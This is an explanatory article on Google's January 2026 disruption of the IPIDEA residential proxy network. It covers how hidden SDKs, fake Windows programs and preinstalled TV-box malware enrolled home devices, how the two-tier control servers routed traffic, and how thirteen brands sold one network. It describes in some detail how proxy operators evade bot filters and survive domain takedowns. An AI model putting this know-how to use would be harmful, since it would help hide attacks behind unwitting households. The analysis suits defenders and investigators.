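# Google's disruption of the IPIDEA residential proxy network

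## What a residential proxy network is and what happened to IPIDEA

IPIDEA was a Chinese company that rented out the internet connections of millions of phones, computers and television boxes in people's homes. It sold residential proxies, which send a customer's traffic through a household's internet connection so that the traffic appears to come from that home. The company advertised itself as the "world's leading provider of IP proxy", according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. Many owners did not know that their devices carried this traffic. On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had disrupted the network and cut the number of devices available to IPIDEA by millions.

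Why would anyone pay to use a stranger's home connection? The answer lies in how the operators of websites judge their visitors.

### Home addresses and data-centre addresses

Every device uses an IP address to communicate over the internet. This number works like the return address on a letter, and a web server needs it to send back a page. At home, the internet service provider assigns an address to the router, and the phones, laptops and televisions connected to the router usually share that address. Cloud companies such as Amazon hold their own large blocks of addresses for the servers in their data centres.

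Anyone can look up who holds a block of IP addresses. The website TrustMyIP describes two common ways: checking the autonomous system number, which identifies the network an address belongs to, and searching the WHOIS databases, which list the address's registered holder. Either lookup is quick enough for a website to run on every visitor.

This matters because people mostly browse from homes and phones, while data-centre machines mostly run programs. A shop that receives a thousand requests an hour from a rented cloud server has good reason to suspect a bot, and it loses few customers by refusing them. The threat-intelligence company Intel 471 points out that security administrators often block some kinds of address outright, such as those from "bulletproof" hosting, an underground business that rents servers to criminals. Blocking a home address is more likely to turn away a paying customer,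 because providers reassign these addresses from time to time and several people may share one.

So website operators tend to trust visitors from home addresses. This was always a rule of thumb, and recent figures suggest that a home address is rather weak evidence that a visitor is harmless. According to The Hacker News's summary of its results, the security firm Forescout traced 59% of the attacks it recorded in 2025 to addresses managed by internet service providers, and 24% to hosting and cloud companies. The 59% includes attacks from hacked routers and infected computers that have nothing to do with proxies, so it doesn't measure the proxy trade.

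### Proxies and exit nodes

A proxy relays someone else's internet traffic. Suppose a customer in another country wants to load a shop's website as though from a home in Chicago. The customer's software sends the request to the proxy provider, which passes it to an enrolled device in a Chicago home. The device fetches the page from the shop's website and sends it back along the same route. The shop's logs record the household's IP address instead of the customer's.

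The last link in this chain is the exit node, the home device through which a customer's traffic reaches the open internet. The request arrives with that device's IP address, which a consumer internet provider issued (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining residential proxy*).

*Resident Evil*, an academic study by Mi, Feng and colleagues from when the business was still "emerging", defines a residential proxy provider by both its method and its purpose. The provider relays customers' traffic through machines in homes, rather than in a data centre, to try to avoid blocking and detection by the destination servers. The definition isn't specific to criminals, because lawful customers are also trying to get past a filter.

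### Lawful uses, and why attackers want the same thing

One lawful use of residential proxies is checking advertisements. A company that has paid for an advertisement in Madrid wants to know whether people there see it. A dishonest publisher can recognise a visitor from a data centre and show that visitor the advertisement, while showing real visitors something else. A check made through a home connection in Madrid is much harder to tell apart from a real visit.

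Price comparison works in a similar way. Retailers may show different prices in different places, and some block the programs their rivals use to collect them. Market researchers also need a local address to see the search results or online catalogues that shoppers in another country see. The news site Catenaa (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report on IPIDEA, listed collecting data and checking advertisements among the legitimate uses of these networks.

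An attacker gets the same benefit from the same product. In password spraying, for example, an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. Ten thousand failed logins from a single server stand out at once, and the defender blocks the address. If the attack is spread over five thousand homes, each address produces only two failures, about as many as a forgetful employee would. The attacker can also choose homes in the victim's country or city so that a login does not look foreign. An investigator who traces the connection finds a device in a family's home, such as a cheap television box, instead of the attacker.

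The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) led the disruption. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in a statement to The Hacker News that with such a network "attackers can hide in plain sight while infiltrating corporate environments".

It is hard to say how much of IPIDEA's business was lawful. Google says IPIDEA was "overwhelmingly used by bad actors", a phrase that *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) quotes with approval. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) is more cautious about residential proxy networks in general, saying that some of their uses are benign but many are not. To support its view, Google reported that more than 550 hacking groups it already tracked had used IPIDEA's exit nodes in a single week of January. This shows that many attackers used the network, but not what share of the traffic was theirs, because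 a count of hacking groups leaves out lawful users such as companies checking their advertisements.

### SDKs, command-and-control servers and botnets

A proxy provider needs its code running on a very large number of home devices. One way to get it there is through a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Developers who want to show a map or take payments usually add someone else's SDK instead of writing the feature themselves. A proxy SDK turns the device into an exit node, and the proxy company pays the developer to include it. The app still works as before, so the device's owner has little reason to notice.

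An enrolled device gets its instructions from a command-and-control server. It usually finds this server by domain name, the readable address that people type into a browser. A defender who takes control of that name can cut the devices off from the operator without accessing the devices themselves.

Security researchers use the same vocabulary for botnets. A botnet is a large set of devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' informed consent, often to mount DDoS attacks, which are attempts to knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic from many devices. By this definition, whether a residential proxy network is a botnet depends on what the device owners knew. In IPIDEA's case, some had bought devices with the proxy software already on them, some had downloaded apps that concealed it, and others had installed it on purpose because IPIDEA offered to pay them for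 their "unused bandwidth".

Uren writes that the owners of devices in such networks usually don't know their devices are being used, which would make most of a network like IPIDEA's a botnet in the ordinary sense. Android Authority, a site about Android phones, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s comparison to an Airbnb for your phone's internet, except that the host never knowingly signed up.

Even the willing participants may not have understood what they were agreeing to. Corrons and Rubín (2026) observe in *Your IP, Their Traffic* that sharing idle bandwidth for a small reward sounds harmless, but it is less obvious that this can mean routing other people's traffic through your home connection. If that traffic is part of an attack, it carries your IP address. Google warned, in a passage Decipher quotes, that participants' internet providers might flag them as suspicious or block them.

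Google does not strictly separate proxy networks from botnets. In a later post about NetNut, another proxy network, Google wrote of proxy operators facing "the degradation of their own botnet". The large proxy services still differ commercially from the small botnets that criminals rent to one another. The network company Lumen compares the operator of a small botnet to an estate agent, for whom the quality and location of each device matter most. The large proxy services want as many reliable devices as they can get, because they compete with other services that offer millions. IPIDEA was one of these large services, and advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily, with 69,000 new ones every day.

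### The announcement of 28 January 2026

GTIG announced the disruption in a technical post, *No Place Like Home Network* (2026). Google had gone to court to take down the domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and market its services. It had also shared technical details of the SDKs with other companies and law enforcement, and set Play Protect, the malware protection built into certified Android devices, to warn users about apps containing the SDKs and remove those apps. SecurityWeek quotes Google's acknowledgement of its partners. The security firm Spur and Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, helped Google understand the extent of residential proxy networks, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare helped stop IPIDEA's domain names from working.

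Google said it believed it had caused "significant degradation" of IPIDEA's network and business and had reduced the pool of available devices "by millions", Babu (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the reduction included more than nine million Android devices. Google made this estimate of its own operation within days of acting, before anyone could know how quickly the network might recover. IPIDEA's spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company had pursued "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" and had promoted itself in unsuitable places, including hacker forums, but that it opposed illegal and abusive conduct.

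*No Place Like Home Network*, Google's post on the disruption, opens by calling IPIDEA "what we believe is one of the largest" residential proxy networks. That description is better than "the world's largest", which appears in the post's title and often in news reports. Providers resell one another's capacity, so the same device can appear in several networks, and GTIG wrote that this overlap makes definitive counts difficult. IPIDEA's own figure of 6.1 million counted addresses rather than devices, and one device can go through several addresses as its internet provider reassigns them.

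### The dates, and the recap that followed

Google announced the disruption on Wednesday 28 January 2026, but coverage spread over more than two weeks has left some confusion about when it happened. Malpedia, a reference library on malware, lists Google's post under that date, and Babu reported it the same day, placing the operation itself in "this week". Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* dates Google's statement to Thursday, a day late. On 30 January, Google published a short version for the general public, *Here’s how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026). Catenaa's article followed on 3 February and Uren's on 6 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), published on 12 February, placed the announcement "at the end of January".

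Many readers will have seen the story in a February edition of The Hacker News's weekly recap, "Weekly Recap: Proxy Botnet, Office Zero-Day, MongoDB Ransoms, AI Hijacks & New Threats", which named IPIDEA "Threat of the Week". The Hacker News also covered the announcement in a separate news report. The recap came out on 1 or 2 February. Its web address places it in February, and *Cybersecurity & Cloud Digest* (2026), a blog that collects links, had listed it by the evening of Monday 2 February.

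The earlier report in The Hacker News is fuller for most purposes, but the recap adds a few details. Home IP addresses in the United States, Canada and Europe were the most desirable. Researchers had linked IPIDEA to large password-guessing attacks by early 2024. A team called Device and Browser Info had published a list of the IP addresses through which IPIDEA's traffic left the network, which website operators could check against their own logs.

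The "AI Hijacks" in the title refer to a separate campaign, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which criminals searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, took them over and sold access to them. The two stories fell in the same week, but The Hacker News reported no connection between this campaign and IPIDEA. An automated summary in OffSeq's *Weekly Recap*, an entry in a database of security threats, wrongly described the attackers as using AI to manipulate other systems, when the AI servers were their target.

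## How home devices were enrolled

IPIDEA's operators put their proxy code in their own VPN apps, paid app developers to include it, and offered cash to people who knowingly installed it. The code also appeared in fake Windows programs that the operators had not distributed themselves, and some television boxes came with proxy software preinstalled. Whether owners agreed to this depends largely on how the software reached their devices.

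### The four SDKs

Google traced four SDKs to the people who ran IPIDEA's proxy brands: Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet. The four overlapped heavily in their code and control servers. According to The Hacker News, the operators marketed the SDKs to developers of apps for Android, Windows, iOS and WebOS, the system on LG's televisions, and paid the developers for each download.

Developers of free apps often have few ways to earn money from them, and users dislike ads. Proxy companies offer another source of income. QuoIntelligence's *Residential Proxies Hide Inside Everyday Apps. Users Carry the Risk* (2026), a study of the trade by a threat-intelligence firm, describes the usual pitch as passive income for little engineering work, with no extra ads and hardly any visible change to the app. The proxy company gets access to all of the app's users through one deal instead of having to recruit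 them individually.

Proxy vendors find developers by emailing them, posting in their online communities and joining discussions about how to make money from apps. Some of the recruitment posts that QuoIntelligence found asked for Android publishers with many daily users in "Tier-1 countries", the industry's term for the richest markets. Vendors had also approached developers of Minecraft add-ons. QuoIntelligence collected these individual examples from across the industry, so they don't show how much of this recruiting IPIDEA did.

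A pitch for Packet SDK is still on a forum for users of the game engine Defold, in the thread *How can apps make money without advertising?* It promised developers that any app with daily active users could earn money. A developer who had looked at Packet SDK's website replied that it seemed to use players' devices to "index information available on public websites", and asked what this was for and what would happen to players with data limits on their internet plans. Another suspected that the real purpose was to use home IP addresses to get around websites' anti-bot filters. This was plausible, since customers pay for residential proxies largely to get past such filters.

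The advertised pay was high, though it's hard to tell what it was for. Castar's profile on the software review site G2, *CastarSDK Reviews*, lists up to $500 per 1,000 "effective exposures". Packet's listing on the software directory SourceForge gives a figure of up to $600 per 1,000 "valid impressions". Both terms come from advertising, where they refer to how often people see an ad, but these SDKs showed no ads. Both listings also tie earnings to the number of active users and their countries, which seems inconsistent with Google's finding that IPIDEA paid per download.

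Proxyway, a site that covers the proxy industry, gives top published rates for 2024–2025 of between a tenth of a cent and three cents per user per day. If an "exposure" meant one user for one day, Castar was offering up to fifty cents, about seventeen times the highest of those rates. If it meant one user for a month, the offer was less than two cents a day, within that range. The monthly reading is more believable, but it is only a guess, and "up to" figures in a sales pitch aren't evidence of what developers received.

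### What happened after installation

Suppose someone downloads a free puzzle game containing one of these SDKs. While the game runs as normal, the SDK contacts one of IPIDEA's control servers for instructions on where to connect next. It then keeps checking for traffic to relay.

Some kinds of app are better suited to enrolling devices than others. QuoIntelligence points to casual games, which reach huge numbers of people, and to battery savers and cleaners, which already run in the background, so users don't wonder why they stay connected. In its profile of the network, *IPIDEA*, the security company Synthient reports finding Packet SDK in apps including SuperFree VPN, DUKTEK TV Premium, SmartTeach, Turbo Game Booster and Bounce Rush.

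GTIG found over 600 Android apps with code that connected to IPIDEA's Tier One servers, the first of its two layers of control. (QuoIntelligence writes "more than 600" and The Hacker News "as many as 600".) They were utilities, games and content apps from several download sources. The number of apps is a poor guide to how many devices each one supplied, because an app counts once however many users it has.

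### IPIDEA's own apps

Besides relying on other developers, IPIDEA's operators controlled the websites of three free VPN services: Galleon VPN, Radish VPN and Aman VPN, which had closed by the time of Google's announcement. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through the provider's server, so websites see the server's IP address instead of the user's. People often install one for privacy, but these apps contained either the Hex or the Packet SDK, which let strangers use the user's IP address.

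A free VPN is good cover for a proxy because users expect it to run all the time and handle a lot of traffic, and may well blame the VPN for any slowness. In the argument over consent, IPIDEA can blame outside developers who fail to tell users about an SDK, but it can't do this with the VPN apps, because the same people controlled the VPN services and the SDKs inside them.

The operators also released apps that only shared the user's internet connection. They promised "easy cash" to people who would let the app use their "unused bandwidth", the connection capacity a household isn't using. Unlike people whose devices were enrolled through hidden SDKs, these users knew they were sharing something. Google told the public never to "share" their internet with programs they don't trust, advice that applies to both the apps and the SDKs.

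### The Windows programs

On Windows, GTIG identified 3,075 distinct program files that had contacted at least one Tier One domain. Some posed as Windows Update, or as OneDriveSync, a name that suggests Microsoft's file-storage service. Security researchers call programs like these, which look harmless but carry hidden code, trojanised. As with the Android apps, the count needs some care, because each new version of a program is a new file. There were probably fewer than 3,075 different programs.

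GTIG found that IPIDEA's operators did not distribute these trojanised programs directly. Payment per download suggests that dishonest developers did. If IPIDEA paid for every new device, a developer could disguise the SDK as a system update, spread it through pirated software or misleading downloads, and earn the same money as by writing a useful app. QuoIntelligence describes the Windows files as containing IPIDEA's SDKs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

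If the explanation is right, IPIDEA could truthfully deny tricking anyone into installing a fake Windows Update, but it would still have paid the people who did and sold the internet connections they brought in.

### Television boxes and BadBox 2.0

Some devices came with proxy software already installed. The main examples are cheap, off-brand Android television boxes, which many people buy to watch pirated films and sport. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on Krebs on Security (2026) that a considerable share of these boxes, and of some digital photo frames, either come with malware installed or require the buyer to download it from an unofficial app store before the device will do what it was bought for. The malware most often turns the device into a residential proxy for resale.

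The manufacturer is sometimes responsible. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that GTIG concluded in November 2026 that one Chinese company had put such malware, known as XCPE, on more than 1.3 million of its boxes. A supplier or distributor could also add the code before a box reaches a shop, and the buyer has no practical way to tell.

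BadBox 2.0 is the best-known botnet of this kind. The security company HUMAN Security (2025) described it in March 2025 as a China-based operation that had compromised more than a million off-brand devices. It grew out of an earlier operation, BadBox, which the company had exposed in October 2023. By June 2025 the FBI was warning that BadBox 2.0 had infected millions of devices.

The botnet mainly targeted cheap devices running the open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without Google's certification. According to a diagram in HUMAN Security's *Unboxing BADBOX 2.0*, a new box might fetch an infected app when it first started up, or its owner might later download an infected copy of an ordinary app or use an unofficial app store. CGU (2025), a summary from Claremont Graduate University, reports that the operators made money from the same devices by selling access to their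 IP addresses without the users' permission and by loading advertisements in hidden windows.

In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people or entities in China, alleging that they ran the BadBox 2.0 botnet and its proxy business. Six months later, when it announced the IPIDEA disruption, GTIG wrote that IPIDEA's SDKs "played a key role in adding devices to" several botnets, including BadBox 2.0 and the more recent Kimwolf, and that criminals then used IPIDEA's proxy software to control them.

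In a Chinese-language statement summarised in iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*, IPIDEA denied being BadBox 2.0's operator, controller or technology provider. The company said it had never run a botnet or profited from one, complained that GTIG had not contacted it before publishing, and asked Google to work with it on a compliance review.

In the passage that Decipher quotes, GTIG says that IPIDEA's software helped to build and control the BadBox 2.0 botnet, not that IPIDEA operated it. Only IPIDEA's denial of being a "technology provider" contradicts that claim. Both sides could still be describing the same events, because BadBox's operators might have signed up for an SDK like any other developer. IPIDEA's technology would then have been in the botnet without any agreement to supply a botnet. The lawsuit doesn't settle the matter, since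 the defendants are unnamed and reports of the case don't identify IPIDEA as one of them.

### Whether owners consented

According to iTnews, IPIDEA says its partners must show a pop-up when a user first opens any app containing its SDK. It says the pop-up must explain that the device may act as an exit node, which will generate extra traffic and expose the device's public IP address. That would be a fairly good warning for users who read it and knew what an exit node was.

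IPIDEA's pop-up rule applies to developers, and the company has given little evidence that they followed it. The iTnews report includes no audits from IPIDEA and no count of apps that displayed the pop-up or were expelled for omitting it. IPIDEA also admitted that some of its resellers do not strictly carry out the identity checks it requires on customers. Those checks cover the people buying access rather than the device owners, so the admission is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that IPIDEA's rules were not always followed.

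The SDKs' marketing is more damaging. Castar's profile on G2 assured developers that the software "runs completely silently and users will not even notice its existence", and did not mention consent. Read charitably, this was a promise not to bother users who had already agreed. *New Lucrative Opportunity for App Publishers*, a promotional post by Mia, is harder to excuse because it presents as a selling point that users "remain unaware of its presence". It is unclear whether Mia worked for Castar, so the post deserves less weight than the profile.

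Packet SDK's SourceForge listing describes the software as using network permissions "with user consent". But in *What are Other Monetization Methods for Game Apps Besides Ad SDKs?*, the account PacketSDK-App monetization told developers that this required only "a simple addition to your app's privacy policy". Very few people read the privacy policy of a free game, so a disclosure there reaches far fewer users than a pop-up at first launch would. The account also claimed that the SDK only collected IP addresses "for business data analysis", and did not mention that it relayed other people's traffic. A developer who trusted this description would have misinformed users even while trying to be open with them.

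According to Decipher, GTIG says the SDKs enrolled devices secretly and "often without explicit disclosure". SC Media's *Google disrupts IPIDEA residential proxy network used in cybercrime* also reports Google's accusation that devices joined without their owners' knowledge or consent. GTIG had examined the software and could see which apps contacted IPIDEA's servers, but detecting the SDK in an app does not show what the user saw. "Often" is also vague, since it could mean half of the 600 apps or nearly all of them.

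Synthient offers some independent support, rating Packet SDK as high risk "based on a randomized sample of consent practices observed in the wild". Random sampling avoids picking out only the worst apps, but Synthient's public profile doesn't give the sample size or the share of apps that failed to ask for consent. Synthient also warns that finding the SDK in a file does not by itself prove that consent was missing.

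There is clearer evidence about another company's software. Synthient's *Popa*, a June 2026 study, covers an SDK that Synthient links to the proxy provider NetNut. The study reports that the latest version let developers show a consent prompt. Synthient examined more than 20 publishers of apps with the SDK and saw none of them use the prompt. NetNut rejected the study's premises and said that it ran a legitimate network. The finding doesn't show how IPIDEA's partners behaved, but it does show that an SDK's support for consent can mean little when developers decide whether to ask.

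On this evidence, GTIG has the better case, though it is stronger for some routes than for others. A program disguised as Windows Update works only if the user doesn't know what it is, and people who bought television boxes with a proxy already running had no chance to refuse. For the apps with SDKs, the marketing and Synthient's rating both suggest that many users were not properly warned, though the share is unknown. The case is weaker for the "easy cash" apps, because the people who installed them did agree to something.

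Users who agreed to share their connections may not have understood what they were accepting, and such offers are often worded unclearly. QuoIntelligence gives an example involving Bright Data, a competitor of IPIDEA. The terms of service of Ludo Club, a dice game with more than 100 million installs, let players become "peers" on Bright Data's network in exchange for virtual currency. Few players would understand from the word "peer" that strangers' traffic would pass through their home internet connection. When QuoIntelligence tested the game in September 2026, the choice did not appear when the game was first opened. Bright Data replied that its SDK wasn't in the Android version, and that iPhone users reached the consent screen through the settings or a prompt during play.

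The problem is worse on televisions. In June 2026, *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026) reported that a scan of 6,038 LG and Samsung television apps had found proxy SDKs in 2,058 of them. Sutter argues that someone who clicks through a single prompt with a remote control while setting up a television will soon forget it, but the app will keep using the connection for years. Sutter wrote this for Spur, which sells proxy detection tools and was one of Google's partners against IPIDEA, so the company has an interest in the problem looking large. The scan took place after the disruption and covered proxy SDKs in general. However, IPIDEA had offered its SDKs for LG's system too, and a pop-up that satisfied its rule would have had the same weakness on a television.

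Developers also had a commercial reason to ask users quietly or not at all. Massive, a company that sells a competing SDK, reports that about 38% of users agreed when one television streaming app asked them to share bandwidth in return for removing advertisements. This is a vendor's own figure for a single app, but it means that most of those users did not agree even with an incentive. Castar and Packet advertised pay based on the number of active devices, so a developer who asked clearly could expect to lose a good part of that income.

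## How traffic was routed and sold under many brands

IPIDEA's customers sent their traffic to the operators' servers, which passed it to an enrolled device, such as a phone or television, to deliver. The operators sold access to this one system under at least thirteen brand names, and resellers sold it too.

### One request, from purchase to destination

Suppose a market researcher in Berlin wants to see the prices a shop's website shows Americans. The researcher pays for an account with one of IPIDEA's brands and receives a username and password. The researcher then points the price-collecting software at the provider's gateway, a server that accepts customers' traffic.

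Sample code on IPIDEA's homepage in early January 2026 shows that customers could choose a location simply by adding a short tag to their username, such as one for the United States. Another tag set how long they would keep the same home IP address, up to 30 minutes. Customers needed a stable address to log in to an account or fill a shopping basket, because a website may flag a visitor whose address changes partway through. Customers collecting thousands of prices would rather have a new address for each request.

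GTIG reverse-engineered IPIDEA's SDKs to find out what they do on a phone. When a user opens a free game that contains one, the SDK looks up a Tier One server by its domain name and sends it diagnostic information, including the operating system version and a device identifier. It also sends a key that seems to show which developer enrolled the phone. IPIDEA paid developers per download, so it needed a record of whom to pay.

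The Tier One server replies with the IP addresses of several Tier Two servers and instructions on timing. The phone then polls a Tier Two server, contacting it at intervals to check for traffic to relay. The phone has to start the connection because home routers usually block outside connections that no device in the home has requested. Synthient labels some of IPIDEA's servers "backconnect" relays, the industry's term for this arrangement.

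When the request from Berlin arrives, IPIDEA's systems have to match it with an American phone and pass it to a Tier Two server that the phone is polling. The phone picks up a task containing the name of the shop's website and a number for the connection. It then connects to the site, forwards the researcher's data unchanged, and sends the reply back through the Tier Two server to Berlin, so the visit appears to come from an American home.

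This also works when the phone's owner is away from home. In Lumen's example, someone takes an enrolled phone to a coffee shop and joins the Wi-Fi. The coffee shop's connection then becomes part of the proxy network, although nobody there installed anything.

Most websites encrypt their traffic, so neither the phone nor the Tier Two server could normally read the page it was carrying. Both could still identify the website the customer was visiting. A proxy company can therefore refuse to connect customers to certain sites, but it usually can't see what they do on the sites it allows.

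### What the 7,400 Tier Two servers did

GTIG counted about 7,400 Tier Two servers worldwide, including some in the United States. The number changed daily, which suggests that the operators added servers when demand rose. Synthient's *IPIDEA ISP*, another profile of the network, gives a figure of more than 5,000. The two counts may differ because they come from different days.

Tier One servers handled only a short exchange when an app started. Tier Two servers answered the constant polling and carried every page, image and login attempt in both directions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the network would lose nine million Android devices. If that was the size of the whole network, each Tier Two server would have handled about 1,200 devices on average, many of them switched off at any given moment.

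These servers are also the best technical evidence that one group ran the whole business. The SDKs had different names and websites, and Synthient lists separate enrolment domains for Packet, Hex and Castar. But GTIG, quoted in TechNadu's *All Hands on Deck*, found "a single shared pool of Tier Two servers" behind those domains. A phone enrolled through Castar and a computer enrolled through Hex could therefore take instructions from the same machine. CyberInsider reports that the proxy brands also reused this infrastructure, and treats this reuse as confirmation of central control.

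The shared Tier Two servers suggest common control more strongly than shared devices would. Unrelated proxy companies often sell access to the same phone through resale. But whoever runs a Tier Two server decides what traffic each device relays, and competitors have little reason to give one another that control.

GTIG also found that the people who controlled the proxy brands controlled the SDKs' domains. A more innocent arrangement, in which four separate SDK companies rented their control system from one supplier, would explain the shared servers and perhaps the similar code, but not the shared control of the brands and domains.

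### Thirteen brands selling one network

The Hacker News reproduces GTIG's list of thirteen brands. Ten have names that refer to proxies or IP addresses: Ipidea, 360 Proxy, 922 Proxy, ABC Proxy, Cherry Proxy, IP 2 World, Luna Proxy, PIA S5 Proxy, PY Proxy and Tab Proxy. The other three are Door VPN, Galleon VPN and Radish VPN. Some reports give longer lists. TechNadu's has fifteen entries because it includes Galleon VPN twice and adds Aman VPN.

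The list includes both the free VPNs Galleon and Radish, which brought devices into the network, and brands such as Luna Proxy, which sold those devices' connections to customers.

GTIG called the brands "ostensibly independent". A buyer choosing between 922 Proxy and Luna Proxy would have paid the same people either way. Help Net Security notes that the security company Sekoia had already called the residential proxy market's apparent fragmentation an illusion.

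IPIDEA has not publicly explained why it used so many names, but the reasons are probably commercial. Once the devices and servers are in place, a new brand costs little more than a website. Several brands take up more room in search results and on comparison sites, and IPIDEA can charge different prices under each. Separate names also keep different kinds of customer apart. IPIDEA's spokesperson admitted to promotion on hacker forums, which would look bad next to the words "Trusted by Fortune 500 Companies" on the main brand's homepage.

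Having many brands also helps if one of them gets into trouble. Soon after the disruption, Dubois wrote in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* that the websites of several providers possibly linked to IPIDEA were still working.

Dubois, who writes for Proxyway, puts the brands in the context of a price war. More than 20 Hong Kong-based sellers entered the market between 2022 and 2024 and undercut the existing companies. More importantly, in Dubois's view, they popularized unlimited plans, which charged a fixed fee for unmetered use instead of the usual price per gigabyte.

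Large networks can sell traffic cheaply partly because the households pay for the internet connections. Lumen found that the big services backed by malware sell gigabytes of traffic at extremely low prices, usually with little or no monitoring of what customers do. An unlimited plan is equally useful for collecting millions of web pages and for guessing millions of passwords.

### The company behind the brands

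IPIDEA's documented owner is Jiangsu Aidi Information Technology, a company in the Chinese city of Xuzhou. iTnews describes IPIDEA as part of this company, and IPIDEA itself named "Jiangsu Aidi Info&Tech Co., Ltd." as the organisation behind it in a 2022 press release, more than three years before Google acted. According to Synthient, IPIDEA has operated since 2019.

Dubois reports that IPIDEA "controls or is related to" more than a dozen sales brands incorporated in Hong Kong, and Synthient gives the network's internal name as "HK_NETWORK". Dubois's wording is more cautious than Google's claim that the same actors control all thirteen brands.

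Synthient used to classify the brands as resellers of IPIDEA. It now lists them as having shared operators, but it credits that finding to GTIG, so the change isn't independent confirmation. Its profile still describes ABC Proxy, Galleon VPN and PIA S5 Proxy as "downstream brands" with access to IPIDEA's infrastructure. There is good evidence that one group ran the brands, but it is unclear which company legally owned each brand and who owned those companies.

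### How large IPIDEA said it was

The advertised size of IPIDEA's network varied. IPIDEA said it updated 6.1 million addresses daily, and its January 2026 homepage offered more than 60 million residential addresses in over 220 countries and regions. Jiangsu Aidi advertised a pool of more than 100 million, which it described in the same sentence as "self-built" and as provided by "carefully selected partners".

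These totals do not necessarily conflict, since one device can use many addresses over time. A company that counts every address it has ever used will get a far larger number than one that counts the addresses available today, which are the only ones customers can use.

Figures for Australia and New Zealand allow a rough check of IPIDEA's advertised proxy counts. Before its website went offline, IPIDEA advertised over 892,000 proxies in Australia and more than 146,600 in New Zealand. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, told iTNews for *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* that the company had seen 50,902 IPIDEA addresses in the two countries over seven days. The advertised total is about twenty times larger.

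The comparison isn't exact, because IPIDEA's figures included data-centre proxies, Synthient may not have seen every address, and some of the seven days may have fallen after the disruption. Brundage's explanation was that proxy providers typically inflate their numbers. IPIDEA was still a big supplier there, with more than a quarter of the 190,052 residential proxy addresses that Synthient saw from all providers.

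The company's claims about its customers deserve similar caution. In 2022 it said it worked with more than 10,000 companies. By January 2026 the company claimed on its homepage to serve "more than 10,000 data professionals", which is a much smaller claim. It advertised ordinary uses, including web scraping, price monitoring, market research and collecting data for AI.

### Resellers and white-labelling

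A reseller buys access to a proxy network in bulk and sells it to its own customers. In white-labelling, the reseller puts its own brand on the service, so customers may not know whose network they are using. The reseller runs the website, takes payments and handles complaints, while the supplier's servers and devices carry the traffic.

Reselling arrangements are easy to set up. Brundage told Krebs on Security (2025) that providers either approach resellers directly or run programmes that let users resell bandwidth through the provider's platform. The best-documented case is NetNut, another large network. In a post about its July action against NetNut, Google (2026) wrote that it had "high confidence" that many popular proxy brands were white-labelling NetNut's devices.

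GTIG says that IPIDEA's operators controlled its thirteen brands themselves, whereas a white-label brand belongs to an outside company that has a contract with the supplier. The two arrangements look the same to a customer, since both put different names on one network. If GTIG is right, the operators can't blame independent resellers for what the thirteen brands did.

Lumen found that most large providers build their own network of devices and also resell each other's, so a provider with 500,000 devices can offer five million. Having some devices of its own keeps a provider from looking like a middleman.

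IPIDEA both bought and sold proxy access. Lumen saw many proxy services connecting to IPIDEA's systems, probably to resell its addresses. It also saw direct connections between IPIDEA and the control servers of Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, and took these as a sign of a working relationship. Lumen linked at least four large proxy services to IPIDEA in 2025 and 2026, including the Chinese provider Kookeey.

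This makes it hard to say who is responsible for any particular connection. In October 2026, Synthient identified IPIDEA as a reseller of another network, IPWeb. The following month, according to Krebs on Security, GTIG said that infected XCPE television boxes routinely downloaded SDKs from providers including IPWeb. An IPIDEA customer that autumn could therefore have been connecting through a television box that its manufacturer had infected. IPIDEA could attribute the device to IPWeb, which could say that it hadn't infected the box or dealt with the customer.

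Lumen often finds several proxy programs on the same device, so even an investigator who has the device, such as a television box, may struggle to tell which network carried an attack.

Resale also weakens checks on customers. IPIDEA told iTnews it verified customers' names and identity numbers and used facial recognition based on the official databases of the Chinese apps Alipay and WeChat. It said it also kept logs and blocked more than 3.4 million "high risk" domain names in areas such as finance, government and education. These controls would be fairly strict if the company applied them to everyone.

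There are reasons to doubt that IPIDEA's identity check screened customers effectively. The check relied on Alipay and WeChat, which best suit people with Chinese identity documents, yet IPIDEA said its proxy service was not available in mainland China. Foreign customers who bought through a reseller might never have faced the check, a point Synthient also makes about indirect sales, and IPIDEA conceded that some resellers did not apply its rules strictly. Dubois had examined IPIDEA's claims that it screened customers and sourced its addresses ethically, and found little enforcement.

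Google attributes this confusion partly to "intentionally murky ownership structures", which it says combine with reseller agreements and the variety of apps to make providers' claims difficult to verify. The public evidence does not establish intent, because ordinary commercial motives could produce much the same confusion. An investigator who starts from a home IP address may have to get records from several companies, in several countries, before learning a proxy customer's name.

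### Which parts were easy to cut off

Domain names were the weakest part of IPIDEA's design. Devices needed them to find Tier One, and customers needed them to find the storefronts. But a court can order a registration company to hand over a domain, and a company such as Cloudflare can stop running the servers that translate it into an IP address.

Some customers also needed the website domains to use the proxy service. The sample code on IPIDEA's homepage sent traffic to a gateway under the same domain as the website. Once that domain stopped working, software using that gateway would have failed until the customer got a new address.

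The operators had prepared for the loss of a single domain. Synthient's August 2026 detection rule for the Android version of Packet SDK includes a line of encoded text from the software, which decodes to three starting addresses, each on a different domain. A device that couldn't reach one address could try another, so a defender would have to take down all three domains.

The Tier Two servers are much harder to remove. Devices contact them by IP address, so there is no domain name to seize, and each hosting company has to switch off its own machines. That would be slow, because there were thousands of servers in many countries and the list changed daily. The five relay servers that Synthient lists as examples were all hosted by the Singapore arm of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company over which an American court order has less force.

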